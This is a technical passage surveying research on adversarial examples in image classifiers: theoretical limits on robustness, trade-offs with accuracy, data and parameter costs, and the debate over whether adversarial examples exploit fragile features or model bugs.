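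The inequality applies to noisy copies, but an attacker normally starts from a clean picture. For clean pictures, Ford and colleagues had to rely on measurements. They attacked several CIFAR-10 and ImageNet networks with PGD and found that most errors lay at about the distance the flat-boundary formula predicts. One network mistook 0.1% of noisy copies of a panda for a miniature poodle at $\sigma = 0.08$. The formula predicts that the nearest "poodle" is at a distance of 0.246, and PGD found one at 0.189. But an attack that could aim for any wrong label needed a change of only 0.024, so the formula gives only a rough sense of scale. It failed on Mądry and colleagues' adversarially trained MNIST network, which had become more robust to small changes without getting better at handling noise.

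The diagnostic version of the safety argument depends on a link between adversarial errors and ordinary ones. This result supplies part of that link, because noise also occurs without an attacker, for instance when a camera works in poor light. But the link doesn't cover all ordinary changes. Adversarial training helped a CIFAR-10 network with noise and blur, but under the most severe contrast change its accuracy was 55%, compared with about 86% for an ordinary network.

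### A trade-off between accuracy and robustness

The sphere and noise theorems start from a classifier that makes some mistakes, but even a classifier with no errors on ordinary inputs can be vulnerable if the classes are too close together. If an attacker can move a picture by up to $\varepsilon$, then two pictures from different classes that are less than $2\varepsilon$ apart can be moved to the same point, and no classifier can label that point correctly for both. *Classifier-independent Lower-Bounds for Adversarial Robustness* (2020) describes limits of this kind, which depend entirely on how much of one class an attacker can make look like another.

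*Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy* (Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues, 2018) constructs a dataset in which this overlap makes accuracy and robustness conflict. Each input has a label of +1 or −1, one strong feature and many weak ones, say 10,000 of them. The strong feature equals the label 95% of the time and its opposite otherwise. Each weak feature is a random number from a bell curve centred on 0.03 times the label, with a standard deviation of 1. A single weak feature is almost useless, since its sign matches the label only about 51% of the time.

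The average of 10,000 weak features is still centred on 0.03 times the label, but its standard deviation shrinks to $1/\sqrt{10{,}000} = 0.01$. The average has the wrong sign only when it falls at least three standard deviations from its centre, so a classifier that uses its sign is right 99.9% of the time. An attacker who shifts every weak feature by 0.06 against the label moves the centre from 0.03 to −0.03 times the label, and accuracy drops to 0.1%. The strong feature is always +1 or −1, so a shift of 0.06 can't change its sign, and a classifier that uses only this feature is right 95% of the time with or without the attack.

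Could a cleverer classifier get both? Tsipras and colleagues proved that it can't. Let $p$ be the reliability of the strong feature, here 0.95. A classifier with an ordinary error rate of $\mu$ has a robust accuracy of at most

$$\frac{p}{1-p}\,\mu$$

With $p = 0.95$, this bound is $19\mu$. A classifier with 96% ordinary accuracy can have at most 76% robust accuracy. At 99% ordinary accuracy the limit falls to 19%, and at 99.9% it falls to 1.9%.

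The factor of 19 comes from the relative frequency of two kinds of input that the classifier cannot tell apart. An attacker can take an input whose label and strong feature are both +1 and shift its weak features so that they look like those of the other class. The result looks exactly like an untouched input labelled −1 whose strong feature is wrong, so the classifier has to give both the same answer. For high ordinary accuracy it should answer −1, which is right for the untouched input. But such untouched inputs make up only 5% of their class, while the attacked ones make up 95% of theirs. For each point of accuracy the classifier gains on the untouched inputs, it therefore loses 19 points on the attacked ones.

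The result depends on the assumption that no feature of the data is both robust and more than 95% reliable. This looks doubtful for photographs, since people recognize attacked images correctly. Tsipras and colleagues reply that people score lower than the best models on some benchmarks, possibly because those models use brittle patterns that people ignore. They also found a similar effect on MNIST, where an ordinary linear classifier gave weight to pixels only weakly related to the label and a robust one didn't. When they trained ordinary classifiers on increasing numbers of these weakly related pixels, accuracy rose and robustness fell.

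That is decent evidence that the mechanism exists in real data, but it doesn't show that the trade-off is steep or that no better features are available. Adversarial training doesn't always reduce ordinary accuracy either. On MNIST, it improved accuracy when there were few training examples and reduced it only as the training set grew.

### The cost in data and in parameters

Even where accurate and robust classifiers exist, learning one may take more data than learning a classifier that is only accurate. In *Adversarially Robust Generalization Requires More Data*, Schmidt, Santurkar and colleagues (2018) studied two classes shaped like round clouds in $d$ dimensions, with centres at $\theta$ and $-\theta$. Each coordinate of $\theta$ is about 1 in size, and the noise in each coordinate can be much larger, up to a constant times $d^{1/4}$. A single labelled example is enough to learn a classifier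 with 99% ordinary accuracy, but robust accuracy against an $\ell_\infty$ budget of $\varepsilon$ takes about $\varepsilon^2\sqrt{d}$ examples, to within a factor of $\log d$.

The $\sqrt{d}$ can be derived from the linear classifier that uses the one example as its weights, which are mostly noise. On an ordinary input, the noise largely cancels, and the true signal, which adds up to about $d$, determines the answer. An attacker who uses Goodfellow and colleagues' linear trick subtracts $\varepsilon$ times the sum of the weights' absolute values, noise included, which comes to about $\varepsilon d \times d^{1/4} = \varepsilon d^{5/4}$. Averaging $n$ examples divides the noise by $\sqrt{n}$, so the signal again exceeds the attack's effect once $\varepsilon d^{5/4}/\sqrt{n}$ is below $d$, which requires $n$ to be above $\varepsilon^2\sqrt{d}$.

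Schmidt and colleagues proved that no other learning method, linear or not, does much better. Since $\sqrt{d}$ is 55 for CIFAR-10 and 388 for the larger photographs, many more pictures could be needed. The theorem doesn't specify the constants, however, so it doesn't give a number.

The result also depends on the shape of the clouds. In a second model, where every coordinate is either +1 or −1, the need for extra training data disappears if the classifier first rounds each value to +1 or −1, because rounding removes any small perturbation. MNIST digits are almost purely black and white, and adding a similar rounding step to a network gave nearly the best robustness then known against changes of up to 0.1. Photographs have too many intermediate shades for this to work.

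CIFAR-10 behaved more like the clouds. An adversarially trained network correctly classified practically all of its training photographs under attack, but only 47% of the test photographs. Without an attack, it correctly classified 87% of the test photographs. The gap between training and test results under attack may well come from a shortage of data. If so, more data would help, and the vulnerability is unavoidable only when the amount of data is fixed.

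Bubeck and Sellke (2021), in *A Universal Law of Robustness via Isoperimetry*, proved a similar result about the size of the model. They measure robustness by the Lipschitz constant, which is the steepest slope of the model's output anywhere. If the score for an input is 1 and the slope is never more than 2, no change shorter than one half can bring the score down to zero. Fitting $n$ data points takes roughly $n$ parameters. By their law, fitting $n$ noisy points smoothly takes about $nd$. For a model with $P$ parameters, leaving out logarithms and a factor for the noise, the steepest slope is at least about

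$$\sqrt{\frac{nd}{P}}$$

With $P = n$ the slope is at least $\sqrt{d}$, and only when $P$ reaches $nd$ can it drop to about 1.

The proof is a counting argument. Suppose the labels are coin flips and the inputs are $d$-dimensional with a typical length of about 1. Because of concentration of measure, a function whose slope never exceeds $L$ takes nearly the same value on almost all inputs, so its chance of matching $n$ random labels is only about $e^{-nd/L^2}$. A model with $P$ parameters can represent roughly $e^P$ distinguishable functions, so for one of them to fit, $P$ has to be at least about $nd/L^2$. This lower bound is close to the best possible, because a smooth function with a small bump at each training point can fit all the data, and storing the bumps takes $n(d+1)$ numbers.

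The law requires concentrated data, some randomness in the labels, and weights that aren't extremely large. Real labels contain mistakes and real weights are moderate, so concentration is the most doubtful assumption. *A Law of Robustness beyond Isoperimetry* (2022) found that on general data about $n$ parameters may be enough. Without concentration, the guaranteed slope can shrink to around $n^{1/d}$, according to the summary in *Does Order Matter* (2026). For the 60,000 MNIST digits with 784 pixels each, that slope is 1.01, which guarantees practically nothing. With concentration and 60,000 parameters, the guaranteed slope would be 28.

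Bubeck and Sellke compared their law with Mądry and colleagues' MNIST experiments, a comparison they call highly speculative. The digits have 784 pixels but far fewer ways of varying, so they assumed an effective dimension between 15 and 150, which puts $nd$ between about one and ten million. In the experiments, robust accuracy jumped from 10% to 90% at around 200,000 parameters and reached 95% at around three million. The law's estimate is therefore roughly right, though it relies on a generous choice of dimension. For ImageNet, the same reasoning gives 10 to 100 billion parameters, while robustly trained networks at the time had at most about one billion. Bubeck and Sellke suggested that good robust models for ImageNet might be missing only because nobody had trained a large enough one.

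Under the law, large size is at most necessary for robustness and does not guarantee it. The law also does not apply if training stops before the model starts to memorise label noise. A Lipschitz constant measures a function's steepest slope, which may occur far from any real image. Bubeck and Sellke point out that a function can fit all the data and still be almost flat nearly everywhere.

### Networks with random weights

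Enlarging images without adding information can separate the limits of the data from the effects of training. Shafahi and colleagues did this by replacing each pixel of an MNIST digit with a block of identical pixels. They proved that when the side of the picture doubles, the $\ell_2$ change needed to defeat every possible classifier also doubles. The picture's own $\ell_2$ norm doubles too, so the larger digits are inherently no easier to attack. Yet ordinary networks trained on the larger digits were much more vulnerable. Adversarially trained networks could withstand twice the change each time the side doubled, as the theorem implies. The extra vulnerability of the ordinary networks must therefore have come from the networks and their training.

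Part of a network's vulnerability may exist before training begins. A new network starts with random weights, and a series of papers has shown that such networks already have adversarial examples. Since an untrained network has not yet learned correct answers, "adversarial example" here means a small change to the input that flips the sign of the output. In *Most ReLU Networks Suffer from ℓ² Adversarial Perturbations* (2020), Daniely and Shacham fixed an input $x$ with $d$ coordinates and drew the weights of a ReLU network at random. The units in such a network pass on positive numbers unchanged and replace negative ones with zero. For most draws, a change of length around $\|x\|/\sqrt{d}$ was enough to flip the sign. For a large photograph, this is about a quarter of one percent of the length of the input.

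Their proof needed each layer to be much narrower than the one before. Bartlett and colleagues, in *Adversarial Examples in Multi-Layer Random ReLU Networks* (2021), relaxed this condition for networks of constant depth and showed that wide random networks are vulnerable because they are very close to linear in a fairly large ball around the input. Individual units switch on and off abruptly, but the combined effect of this switching on the slope is small and shrinks as the layers get wider. Goodfellow and colleagues' linear explanation is therefore essentially right for these networks, even though an attack crosses many points where units switch.

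*Existence of Adversarial Examples for Random Convolutional Networks via Isoperimetric Inequalities* (2025) later extended the result to random convolutional networks of any width. Daniely's proof again used concentration, but on the set of all rotations. It didn't show how to find the adversarial examples, and the changes were larger than necessary. Daniely and Mehalel improved on both counts in *Most Convolutional Networks Suffer from Small Adversarial Perturbations* (2026). They proved that a single gradient step of length around $\|x\|/\sqrt{d}$ flips the output with a probability of at least 95%. Their proof requires a fixed number of layers, layers that don't widen much, and smooth units, which excludes the plain ReLU.

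Their argument shows neatly why one step is enough. They prove three facts about a random convolutional network, each of which holds with high probability. The output at the starting input is at most some constant $a$ in size. The slope there is at least some constant $C$. And within a distance of $2a/C$ the slope changes by no more than $C/3$, so it stays above $2C/3$ the whole way. Someone who walks downhill for a distance of $2a/C$ therefore lowers the output by at least

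$$\frac{2a}{C}\times\frac{2C}{3} = \frac{4a}{3}$$

This is more than $a$, so the sign flips. The constants don't grow with the size of the picture, but the picture's length does, so for large pictures the walk is tiny relative to that length.

These theorems have the opposite weakness to the sphere results. They hold for practically any input, including real photographs, but they assume random weights, which the networks people use don't have. A random network's output is close to zero by chance, so a small change to the input can flip its sign. A trained network's output is usually further from zero, so an attacker has to change the input more, unless training has also made the output more sensitive to such changes. The theorems still make the vulnerability of trained networks less surprising, because they show that networks are vulnerable before training begins.

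### What training does when a robust classifier exists

Training can also fail to find a perfect classifier where one exists, as the concentric spheres show. A classifier can separate the two spheres by checking whether a point's distance from the centre is above or below 1.15. This rule classifies every point on both spheres correctly, so an attacker who stays on the spheres cannot cause an error. *A Spectral View of Adversarially Robust Features* (2018) constructs a feature for this dataset that makes a nearly perfect classifier possible even under attack. Classifying a new point by its nearest training example fails here, because points on the outer sphere are generally closer to the inner sphere than to each other.

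Gilmer and colleagues tested a small network that could represent the perfect solution. It squares its hidden values, so its decision boundary is an ellipsoid, a stretched sphere given by

$$\sum_{i=1}^{d} \alpha_i z_i^2 = 1$$

The $z_i$ are the coordinates of the input after a rotation. The network is perfect exactly when every $\alpha_i$ lies between $1/1.3^2 \approx 0.59$ and 1. In 500 dimensions, with an unlimited supply of training points, the trained network was perfect. With a million training points, more than half of the 500 coefficients were outside this range, and adversarial examples existed. The network still made no errors on 20 million random test points, because for a typical point the effects of the coefficients that are too large and those that are too small cancel out.

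They then started the network from a perfect solution and trained it further. The average loss fell, the worst-case loss rose sharply, and adversarial examples appeared within 1,000 steps. Training continues to change a network that already answers correctly, because the loss keeps falling as the network becomes more confident about typical points. Some changes that raise its average confidence also move the decision boundary across a rare point, with little effect on the average loss. This experiment used one small network and artificial data, but it clearly shows training creating a vulnerability that nothing in the data required.

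Tsipras and colleagues prove a similar result for their dataset of one strong and many weak features. They use a support vector machine, a standard method for fitting linear classifiers, and assume that the weak features are slightly more informative than in the example above. If there are 10,000 of them, each is centred on at least 0.04 times the label. The classifier that minimises the average loss gets over 99% of ordinary inputs right but under 1% of attacked ones. With the same data and type of model, minimising the loss on attacked inputs instead, as adversarial training tries to do, produces a classifier that relies on the strong feature and gets 95% right in both cases. More data would not change this, because the proof already assumes that the learner knows the whole distribution.

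In this example, the robust solution is a few points less accurate on ordinary inputs, while on the spheres it is just as accurate. If photographs are like the spheres, a better training method could in principle make networks robust without reducing their accuracy. If they are like the weak features, developers who want the highest possible score on ordinary inputs will keep getting fragile models, because the fragile patterns help to predict the label.

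## Experiments on training data: flaw or learned feature

Tsipras and colleagues' dataset of strong and weak features is artificial, so it can't show whether photographs contain fragile patterns that predict the label. Several members of that group later looked for such patterns in real images. In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019) altered standard training sets, trained new networks on them, and tested what the networks had learned. They concluded that adversarial examples arise because networks rely on fragile patterns that help them classify new images. Other researchers reproduced the main results but disagreed about how to interpret them.

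### Useful and robustly useful features

Ilyas and colleagues define their terms for two classes, labelled $y = +1$ and $y = -1$. A feature is any function $f$ that turns an image into a number, such as a measure of how furry the animal in it is. They shift and scale each feature so that it has an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1 over the data. A feature is $\rho$-useful, for some positive number $\rho$, if

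$$\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\big[\,y\cdot f(x)\,\big]\ge\rho$$

This means that the feature tends to have the same sign as the label. It is $\gamma$-robustly useful if the agreement survives an attack:

$$\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\Big[\inf_{\delta\in\Delta}\,y\cdot f(x+\delta)\Big]\ge\gamma$$

Here $\Delta$ is the set of perturbations the attacker may use, and inf is the lowest value they can produce. A useful, non-robust feature meets the first condition for some $\rho > 0$ but fails the second for every $\gamma \ge 0$. An attacker can therefore make it point to the wrong label on average.

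In Tsipras and colleagues' dataset, the strong feature equals the label 95% of the time, so its usefulness is 0.95 − 0.05 = 0.90, and the attack doesn't change this value. The average of the 10,000 weak features, scaled as the definition requires, has a usefulness of about 0.95, but the attack changes it to about −0.95. Ordinary training favours features only for their usefulness, so it slightly favours the average, which is the fragile feature.

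### Training on mislabelled images

The main experiment tests whether a network can learn to classify photographs from non-robust features alone. On CIFAR-10, Ilyas and colleagues proceeded as follows:

1. They trained an ordinary network on the original photographs.
2. They took a training photograph, say of a dog, picked a target label such as "cat", and used PGD to make the network call the photograph a cat. The $\ell_2$ budget was 0.5, or about two brightness steps per colour value if the attack spreads the change evenly.
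3. They labelled the altered photograph "cat", although a person would still see a dog, and did the same with the rest of the training set.
4. They trained a new network on these altered photographs alone and tested it on clean photographs with the correct labels.

They picked the target labels at random in one version and by a fixed rule in the other. The rule gave each class the label of the next one on the list, so every dog was labeled "frog". They also tried both versions on Restricted ImageNet, a set of larger photographs sorted into nine groups of animals. Crawford, Khanna and colleagues repeated the CIFAR-10 experiment in *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal* (2026). The table gives accuracy on clean test photographs.

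| Training images | CIFAR-10, Ilyas and colleagues | CIFAR-10, Crawford and colleagues | Restricted ImageNet, Ilyas and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original images, correct labels | 95.3% | 94.1% | 96.6% |
| Altered images, random target labels | 63.3% | 62.0% | 87.9% |
| Altered images, fixed target labels | 43.7% | 33.4% | 64.4% |

Random guessing would score 10% on CIFAR-10. The Restricted ImageNet figures are harder to interpret because 118 of the 203 ImageNet categories that make up its nine groups are dogs, so a network that always answered "dog" would score about 58%. But neither altered training set would teach a network to always answer "dog", since the random labels favour no group and the fixed rule relabels every dog.

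The fixed rule is a stricter test than random labels, which make the visible animal uninformative about the label. Under the fixed rule, the visible animal perfectly predicts the wrong label, so a network that learned from it would label clean photographs of dogs "frog" and get almost nothing right. The network that Ilyas and colleagues trained gave clean photographs their true label 43.7% of the time and the shifted label only 16.2% of the time.

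As a check, they made another fixed-label set by attacking an adversarially trained network, which is much harder to fool. A new network trained on those images gave the true label 5.8% of the time and the shifted label 65.5%, so it had learned from the visible animal.

The result supports the view that networks use real but fragile patterns because the clean test photographs contain no perturbations. If the first network had merely given a large weight to a pattern that means nothing in natural images, the attack would have added that pattern, and the second network would have learned to use it. But the pattern would be no more common in clean photographs of cats than in other clean photographs, so the second network would have scored no better than chance. It scored much better, so at least some of what the attack added to the dogs must also occur in ordinary photographs of cats.

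The same idea could explain transfer, since separately trained networks may pick up the same fragile patterns from similar data. Ilyas and colleagues trained five network designs on fixed-label images made by attacking a ResNet-50, a widely used image network. The designs that learned most from these images were also fooled most often by attacks made on the ResNet-50. This is some evidence for the explanation, but five designs are a small sample, and those most similar to the ResNet-50 might both learn more from the images and be fooled more often for some other reason.

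### Other explanations for the result

*Distill*, an online machine-learning journal, invited other researchers to test the work. In *A Discussion of Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, Engstrom, Gilmer and colleagues (2019) report no failed replications. They also report that Gabriel Goh and Preetum Nakkiran were sceptical at first, but each reproduced the result with their own code.

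*Robust Feature Leakage* (Goh, 2019) proposed that each perturbation might add a faint trace of the target's robust features, too weak to change what a person sees but learnable by a network from thousands of images. The original team's reply to critics, *Discussion and Author Responses* (Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues, 2019), illustrated this with a feature that is 1 for cats and −1 for dogs, which an attacker can shift by 0.1. If each image is shifted toward a randomly chosen label, half the images labelled "cat" are cats, now at 1.1, and half are dogs, now at −0.9, so their average is 0.1. The images labelled "dog" average −0.1. A network can learn from this difference that higher values indicate cats, even though a shift of 0.1 cannot reverse the feature's sign in any single image.

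To measure the leak, Goh trained a linear classifier on only ten provably robust features. After training on the random-label images, it classified 23.5% of clean photographs correctly, so leakage explains at least part of that result. After training on the fixed-label images, it classified 6.8% correctly, which is worse than guessing. A small leak can't raise accuracy in that version, because the robust features are strongly associated with the wrong label. Goh concluded that non-robust features plausibly account for most of the accuracy in the fixed-label version.

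Wallace (2019), in *Learning from Incorrectly Labeled Data*, showed that this kind of learning doesn't require perturbations. A network can learn from unaltered photographs that are all mislabeled, provided the labels are another network's mistakes. Engstrom and colleagues replied that the same process is at work in both experiments. If a mediocre network labels a horse on grass a "frog" because the picture is green, a second network trained on that label will learn to associate green with frogs, an association that is often correct.

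That reply is convincing, but it means the relearning result shows only that the second network learned patterns the first one used. The evidence that these patterns are fragile is that a change of only about two brightness steps was enough to insert them.

### Removing fragile patterns from the data

If fragile patterns cause the vulnerability, removing them from the training data should reduce it. Ilyas and colleagues tried to remove them using an adversarially trained network. For each training photograph, they picked another at random and adjusted its pixels until the network's last hidden layer, from which it computes its answer, responded almost as it did to the first photograph. They gave the adjusted image the first photograph's label. Because the second photograph was chosen at random, any pattern in it that the network did not use should have been useless for predicting that label.

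They called the result a robust dataset, and made a non-robust one in the same way using an ordinary network. They then trained new networks on both without any attacks during training:

| Training | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy, $\ell_2$ budget 0.25 | Robust accuracy, $\ell_2$ budget 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary, original images | 95.3% | 4.5% | 0.0% |
| Ordinary, non-robust dataset | 87.7% | 0.8% | 0.0% |
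| Ordinary, robust dataset | 85.4% | 48.2% | 21.9% |
| Adversarial, original images | 90.8% | 82.5% | 70.9% |

Ordinary training produced a fragile network from one set of images and a partly robust one from another, so the training method can't be the only cause of fragility. But much of the robustness was lost, partly because the adjusted images differed from natural ones. On new images adjusted in the same way, robust accuracy at a budget of 0.25 was 62.5%.

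Ilyas and colleagues also derived how fragile features arise when the two classes follow Gaussian distributions with means $\mu$ and $-\mu$ and the same covariance matrix $\Sigma$. The most accurate classifier takes the sign of $x^\top\Sigma^{-1}\mu$. The factor $\Sigma^{-1}$ divides each direction by its variance, so a direction in which the data hardly vary can get a very large weight.

Suppose that the first coordinate is centred on ±1 with a standard deviation of 1, and the second on ±0.1 with a standard deviation of 0.01. The second coordinate gives the class away almost perfectly, so the classifier relies on it. Moving the centre of a class by just 0.10 then reaches the decision boundary. For a slightly relaxed version of the problem and small budgets, they proved that adversarial training learns the same centres but replaces $\Sigma$ with

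$$\Sigma_r = \tfrac{1}{2}\Sigma + \tfrac{1}{\lambda}I + \sqrt{\tfrac{1}{\lambda}\Sigma + \tfrac{1}{4}\Sigma^2}$$

Here $I$ is the identity matrix, and $\lambda$ falls as the budget grows. The formula raises the variance by the largest proportion in the directions where it was smallest, so the classifier relies on them less. With $\lambda = 10$, the distance from the centre to the boundary rises to 0.73, while accuracy falls from nearly 100% to about 87%. On this account, the second coordinate predicts the class very well, and it counts as fragile only because people measure perturbations by a distance that ignores how the data vary. Ilyas and colleagues therefore call adversarial examples a "fundamentally human phenomenon".

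### Attacks that teach a new network almost nothing

An attack can also succeed without using such patterns. Nakkiran (2019), in *Adversarial Examples are Just Bugs, Too*, designed attacks that fool one network but not others trained for the same task. He trained ten extra networks $f_1, \dots, f_{10}$ from different random starting weights and used PGD to lower a combined loss:

$$L(f, x, y_{\text{target}}) + \frac{1}{10}\sum_{i=1}^{10} L(f_i, x, y)$$

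Lowering the first term pushes the attacked network $f$ towards the target label, and lowering the second keeps the other ten networks on the correct label. With an $\ell_\infty$ budget of 8/255, these attacks succeeded against $f$ 98.6% of the time but produced the same wrong label in a freshly trained network only 0.8% of the time, compared with 52.1% for ordinary PGD.

Nakkiran then repeated the fixed-label experiment with the non-transferring attacks. The new network gave clean photographs their true label 2.5% of the time and the shifted label 75.9% of the time, so it had learned from the visible animal. In the replication by Crawford and colleagues, training on such attacks gave a clean accuracy of 11.3% with random target labels and 7.8% with fixed ones, compared with 62.0% and 33.4% for ordinary attacks. Although these attacks fooled the first network, the second learned almost nothing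 from them about labelling clean images correctly.

The same effect appears in a toy problem with no fragile patterns in the data. Nakkiran generated images that were all black or all white apart from slight pixel noise, and gave 10% of them the wrong label. A classifier that uses overall brightness to separate the classes can withstand changes of up to 0.9 to every pixel, on a scale where black is −1 and white is 1. But when he trained a network on 10,000 such images until it had memorised nearly all the labels, including the wrong ones, changes of up to 0.01 per pixel could flip its answer on almost every test image. When he stopped training after one pass through the data, the network was robust. This fits Bubeck and Sellke's finding that a network needs a steep slope to memorise noisy labels unless it is very large.

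Nakkiran also objects that the definition of a non-robust feature is empty. For any robust feature, there is another function that agrees with it on all real images but changes abruptly very close to them, so every dataset has non-robust features by this definition. *Two Examples of Useful, Non-Robust Features* (Goh, 2019) gives a more concrete example, in which the sum of a useful, robust pattern and a useless, fragile one fits the definition.

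The objection to the definition is right, but it doesn't undermine the experiment. Ilyas and colleagues point out that an attack on Goh's combination would reverse only its useless part. A network trained on the fixed-label images would then associate the useful part with the wrong label and fail on clean photographs.

The two sides hardly disagree that bugs exist. Engstrom and colleagues say they meant only that some adversarial examples come from useful features, so fixing all the bugs wouldn't make networks robust. They add that Nakkiran's result strengthens the link between useful features and transfer, because networks trained on the attacks that didn't transfer also didn't learn to classify normal images.

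Another of their arguments is weaker. They say that networks trained on fixed-label images follow the fragile patterns more than the visible animal, which would be surprising if PGD added only a slight trace of those patterns. The networks did so in their own experiment and, by a smaller margin, in Nakkiran's replication with $\ell_2$ attacks. But with ordinary $\ell_\infty$ attacks, his network followed the visible animal more, giving the shifted label 40.4% of the time and the true one 23.7%.

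The fixed-label experiment also suggests a way to poison training data. Suppose an attacker perturbs each dog towards "frog", the next label on the list, but keeps the label "dog", and treats every other class the same way. The changes are invisible, so the training set still looks correct to anyone who inspects it. This is the original experiment with all the labels moved back by one, so the trained network should call clean dogs "deer", the label before "dog". From the figures that Ilyas and colleagues reported, Nakkiran deduced that an attacker who perturbs every training image could get the chosen wrong answer 43.7% of the time.

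### Learning without labels

The networks in these experiments all learned from labelled images. In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2023) asked whether non-robust features also help networks that learn without labels. They tried three methods. Contrastive learning trains a network to give similar internal responses to two altered versions of the same picture, masked image modelling trains it to fill in hidden patches, and diffusion trains it to remove noise. For each method, they trained a network on the non-robust dataset, added a linear classifier, and divided its accuracy by the accuracy the same method achieved with ordinary photographs.

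On this scale, robust features from CIFAR-10 scored at least 0.791 with every learning method, including ordinary labelled training, while non-robust features scored as low as 0.307. On Tiny-ImageNet, a harder set with 200 classes, the lowest scores were 0.672 for robust features and 0.134 for non-robust ones. Adversarial examples also transferred well between different network designs trained with labels, but poorly between learning methods, even when the design was the same. Li and colleagues concluded that non-robust features are shortcuts that work for one learning method and don't capture anything essential about the images.

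The title of Li and colleagues' paper overstates this result. They count a feature as real only if it helps every learning method, whereas Ilyas and colleagues require only that it predict the label. Training a network to fill in missing patches is unlikely to teach it a pattern too faint to affect the picture, however well that pattern predicts the label. The features also came from a network trained with labels, which favours labelled training. When Li and colleagues extracted features from a contrastively trained network instead, contrastive learning reached 60.0% accuracy with them and labelled training only 18.7%. Each method may well learn fragile patterns of its own.

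The finding doesn't weaken the diagnostic version of the safety argument, because a shortcut that works only for labelled training can still make a classifier fail in a new hospital. *Natural Jammers* (2026) reports that non-robust features can mislead standard networks even on unmodified photographs. If other researchers confirm this, it would be direct evidence that adversarial errors and some ordinary errors have the same source.

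### Measuring the share of bugs

Crawford and colleagues use the term "adversarial bug" for an adversarial example that exploits a quirk of one trained model rather than a predictive pattern in the data. To estimate how many successful attacks are bugs, they rely on the observation that networks trained on the same data from different random starting weights usually learn similar decision boundaries. An attack that alters a pattern in the data should change the other networks' answers too, while one that exploits a quirk of a single network should leave them about the same.

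For each network they attacked, they trained four more with the same design and training method and averaged the class probabilities that the four gave. Writing this average as $\tilde f$, they scored each adversarial example by

$$JS_\Delta = \frac{JS\big(\tilde f(x),\,\tilde f(x_{\text{adv}})\big)}{\rho}$$

$JS$ is the Jensen–Shannon distance, which is zero when two sets of probabilities are identical and grows as they diverge. The divisor $\rho$ is the average distance between clean images of the two classes involved. If an attack makes a network classify a dog as a cat, a score of 1 means that the other networks' outputs changed as much as they would between an ordinary dog and an ordinary cat. A score near 0 indicates a bug.

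They checked the measure by applying the random flips, crops, rotations and colour changes used in training. Ordinary adversarial examples kept their target label 95.1% of the time. Examples built not to transfer kept it only 3.9% of the time, and 85.7% of them went back to their original label. This supports the view that the two kinds of attack work differently.

The table shows the results for CIFAR-10. Every successful attack with a score below 0.10 counts as a bug. The last two columns are for a network trained with sharpness-aware minimisation (SAM).

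| $\ell_\infty$ budget | Standard: robust accuracy | Standard: bugs among successful attacks | SAM: robust accuracy | SAM: bugs among successful attacks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1/255 | 66.5% | 64.3% | 79.1% | 27.8% |
| 3/255 | 3.7% | 39.6% | 7.5% | 16.2% |
| 5/255 | 0.7% | 14.5% | 0.7% | 3.8% |
| 8/255 | 0.7% | 0.2% | 0.6% | 0.2% |

The falling share of bugs is measured only among successful attacks, which are much rarer at the smallest budget. The standard network classified 94.1% of clean images correctly, so a budget of 1/255 made it fail on roughly 28% of all test images. Bugs rose from about 18% of all test images at that budget to about 36% at 3/255, then became rare at larger budgets.

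The 0.2% at 8/255 describes what PGD finds when nothing steers it away from features, so the network may still have many bugs at that budget. Nakkiran almost always found non-transferring attacks on a similar network with the same budget. Crawford and colleagues suggest that predictive patterns have the strongest influence on the shape of the loss during training, so an attack that follows the gradient tends to use them.

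Adversarial training protects against both attacks that exploit bugs and attacks that use features. At 8/255, the adversarially trained network had a robust accuracy of 61.6%, and 36.6% of the successful attacks exploited bugs. Attacks that used features made up almost all of the successful ones only at 32/255, where the network's robust accuracy was 1.4%.

SAM, by contrast, protects mainly against bugs. It resembles adversarial training but perturbs the network's weights $w$ instead of the image:

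$$\min_w\;\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\Big[\max_{\|\nu\|\le r} L(w+\nu, x, y)\Big]$$

Here $\nu$ is the change to the weights and $r$ is its largest allowed size. Training this way favours weights that keep the loss low when they change slightly. Crawford and colleagues had plotted the loss around some adversarial examples and found that bugs were in narrow, steep dips, while examples that used features were in broader ones like those around clean images. They therefore expected SAM to remove bugs, and the table shows it removed many.

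Earlier researchers had suggested that SAM helps by making networks learn more robust features. To test this, Crawford and colleagues measured the smallest $\ell_\infty$ perturbation that altered the features. It averaged about 3.3/255 for both the standard and the SAM network, and 13/255 for the adversarially trained one. This is good evidence that bugs and fragile features are separate weaknesses, since SAM reduced bugs but left the features as fragile as before. On SVHN, a set of photographed house numbers, SAM cut the share of bugs at 3/255 from 34.7% to 0.2%, again without making the features more robust.

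### Why robust datasets fall short

Under larger budgets, the robust dataset gives much less protection than the original results suggested. Crawford and colleagues measured a robust accuracy of 2.0% at an $\ell_\infty$ budget of 8/255 for a network trained on such a dataset, against 61.6% with adversarial training. At 3/255, the figures were 42.2% and 83.2%. The 2.0% result doesn't contradict the 48.2% that Ilyas and colleagues reported, because changing every colour value by 8/255 gives a perturbation of $\ell_2$ length 1.74, about seven times their budget of 0.25.

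Robustness also depends on the details of training. Li and colleagues found that adding random flips and crops while training on the same dataset raised robust accuracy at an $\ell_2$ budget of 0.5 from 8.2% to 19.5%. When they trained networks on robust datasets without labels, hardly any robustness remained. They inferred that fragile data can't be the only cause of vulnerability and that models have weaknesses of their own.

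Crawford and colleagues found that bugs, an obvious candidate for such a weakness, made up only 9.6% of successful attacks on the robust-dataset network at 8/255. The network had mostly gone back to using fragile features. When the researchers used it to make a second "robust" dataset, the images looked like the unrelated photographs used as starting points, as they do when an ordinary network guides the process.

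Springer, Mitchell and Kenyon (2021), in *Adversarial Perturbations Are Not So Weird*, offer a likely reason. They propose that many non-robust features respond to small, predictive parts of robust ones, such as a dog's nose or a cat's whiskers. An image containing a dog's robust features also contains its nose, and a network trained in the ordinary way can rely on the nose alone. If this is right, editing the images is not enough to remove non-robust features, because which features a network uses also depends on how it learns.

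### What small image datasets can establish

Small, simple datasets such as CIFAR-10 and SVHN are enough to prove that a phenomenon exists. The relearning experiment shows that at least some real photographs contain predictive but fragile patterns, and Nakkiran's attacks show that bugs exist too. Small datasets also reduce the compute needed to train many networks from scratch, which the ensemble measure requires.

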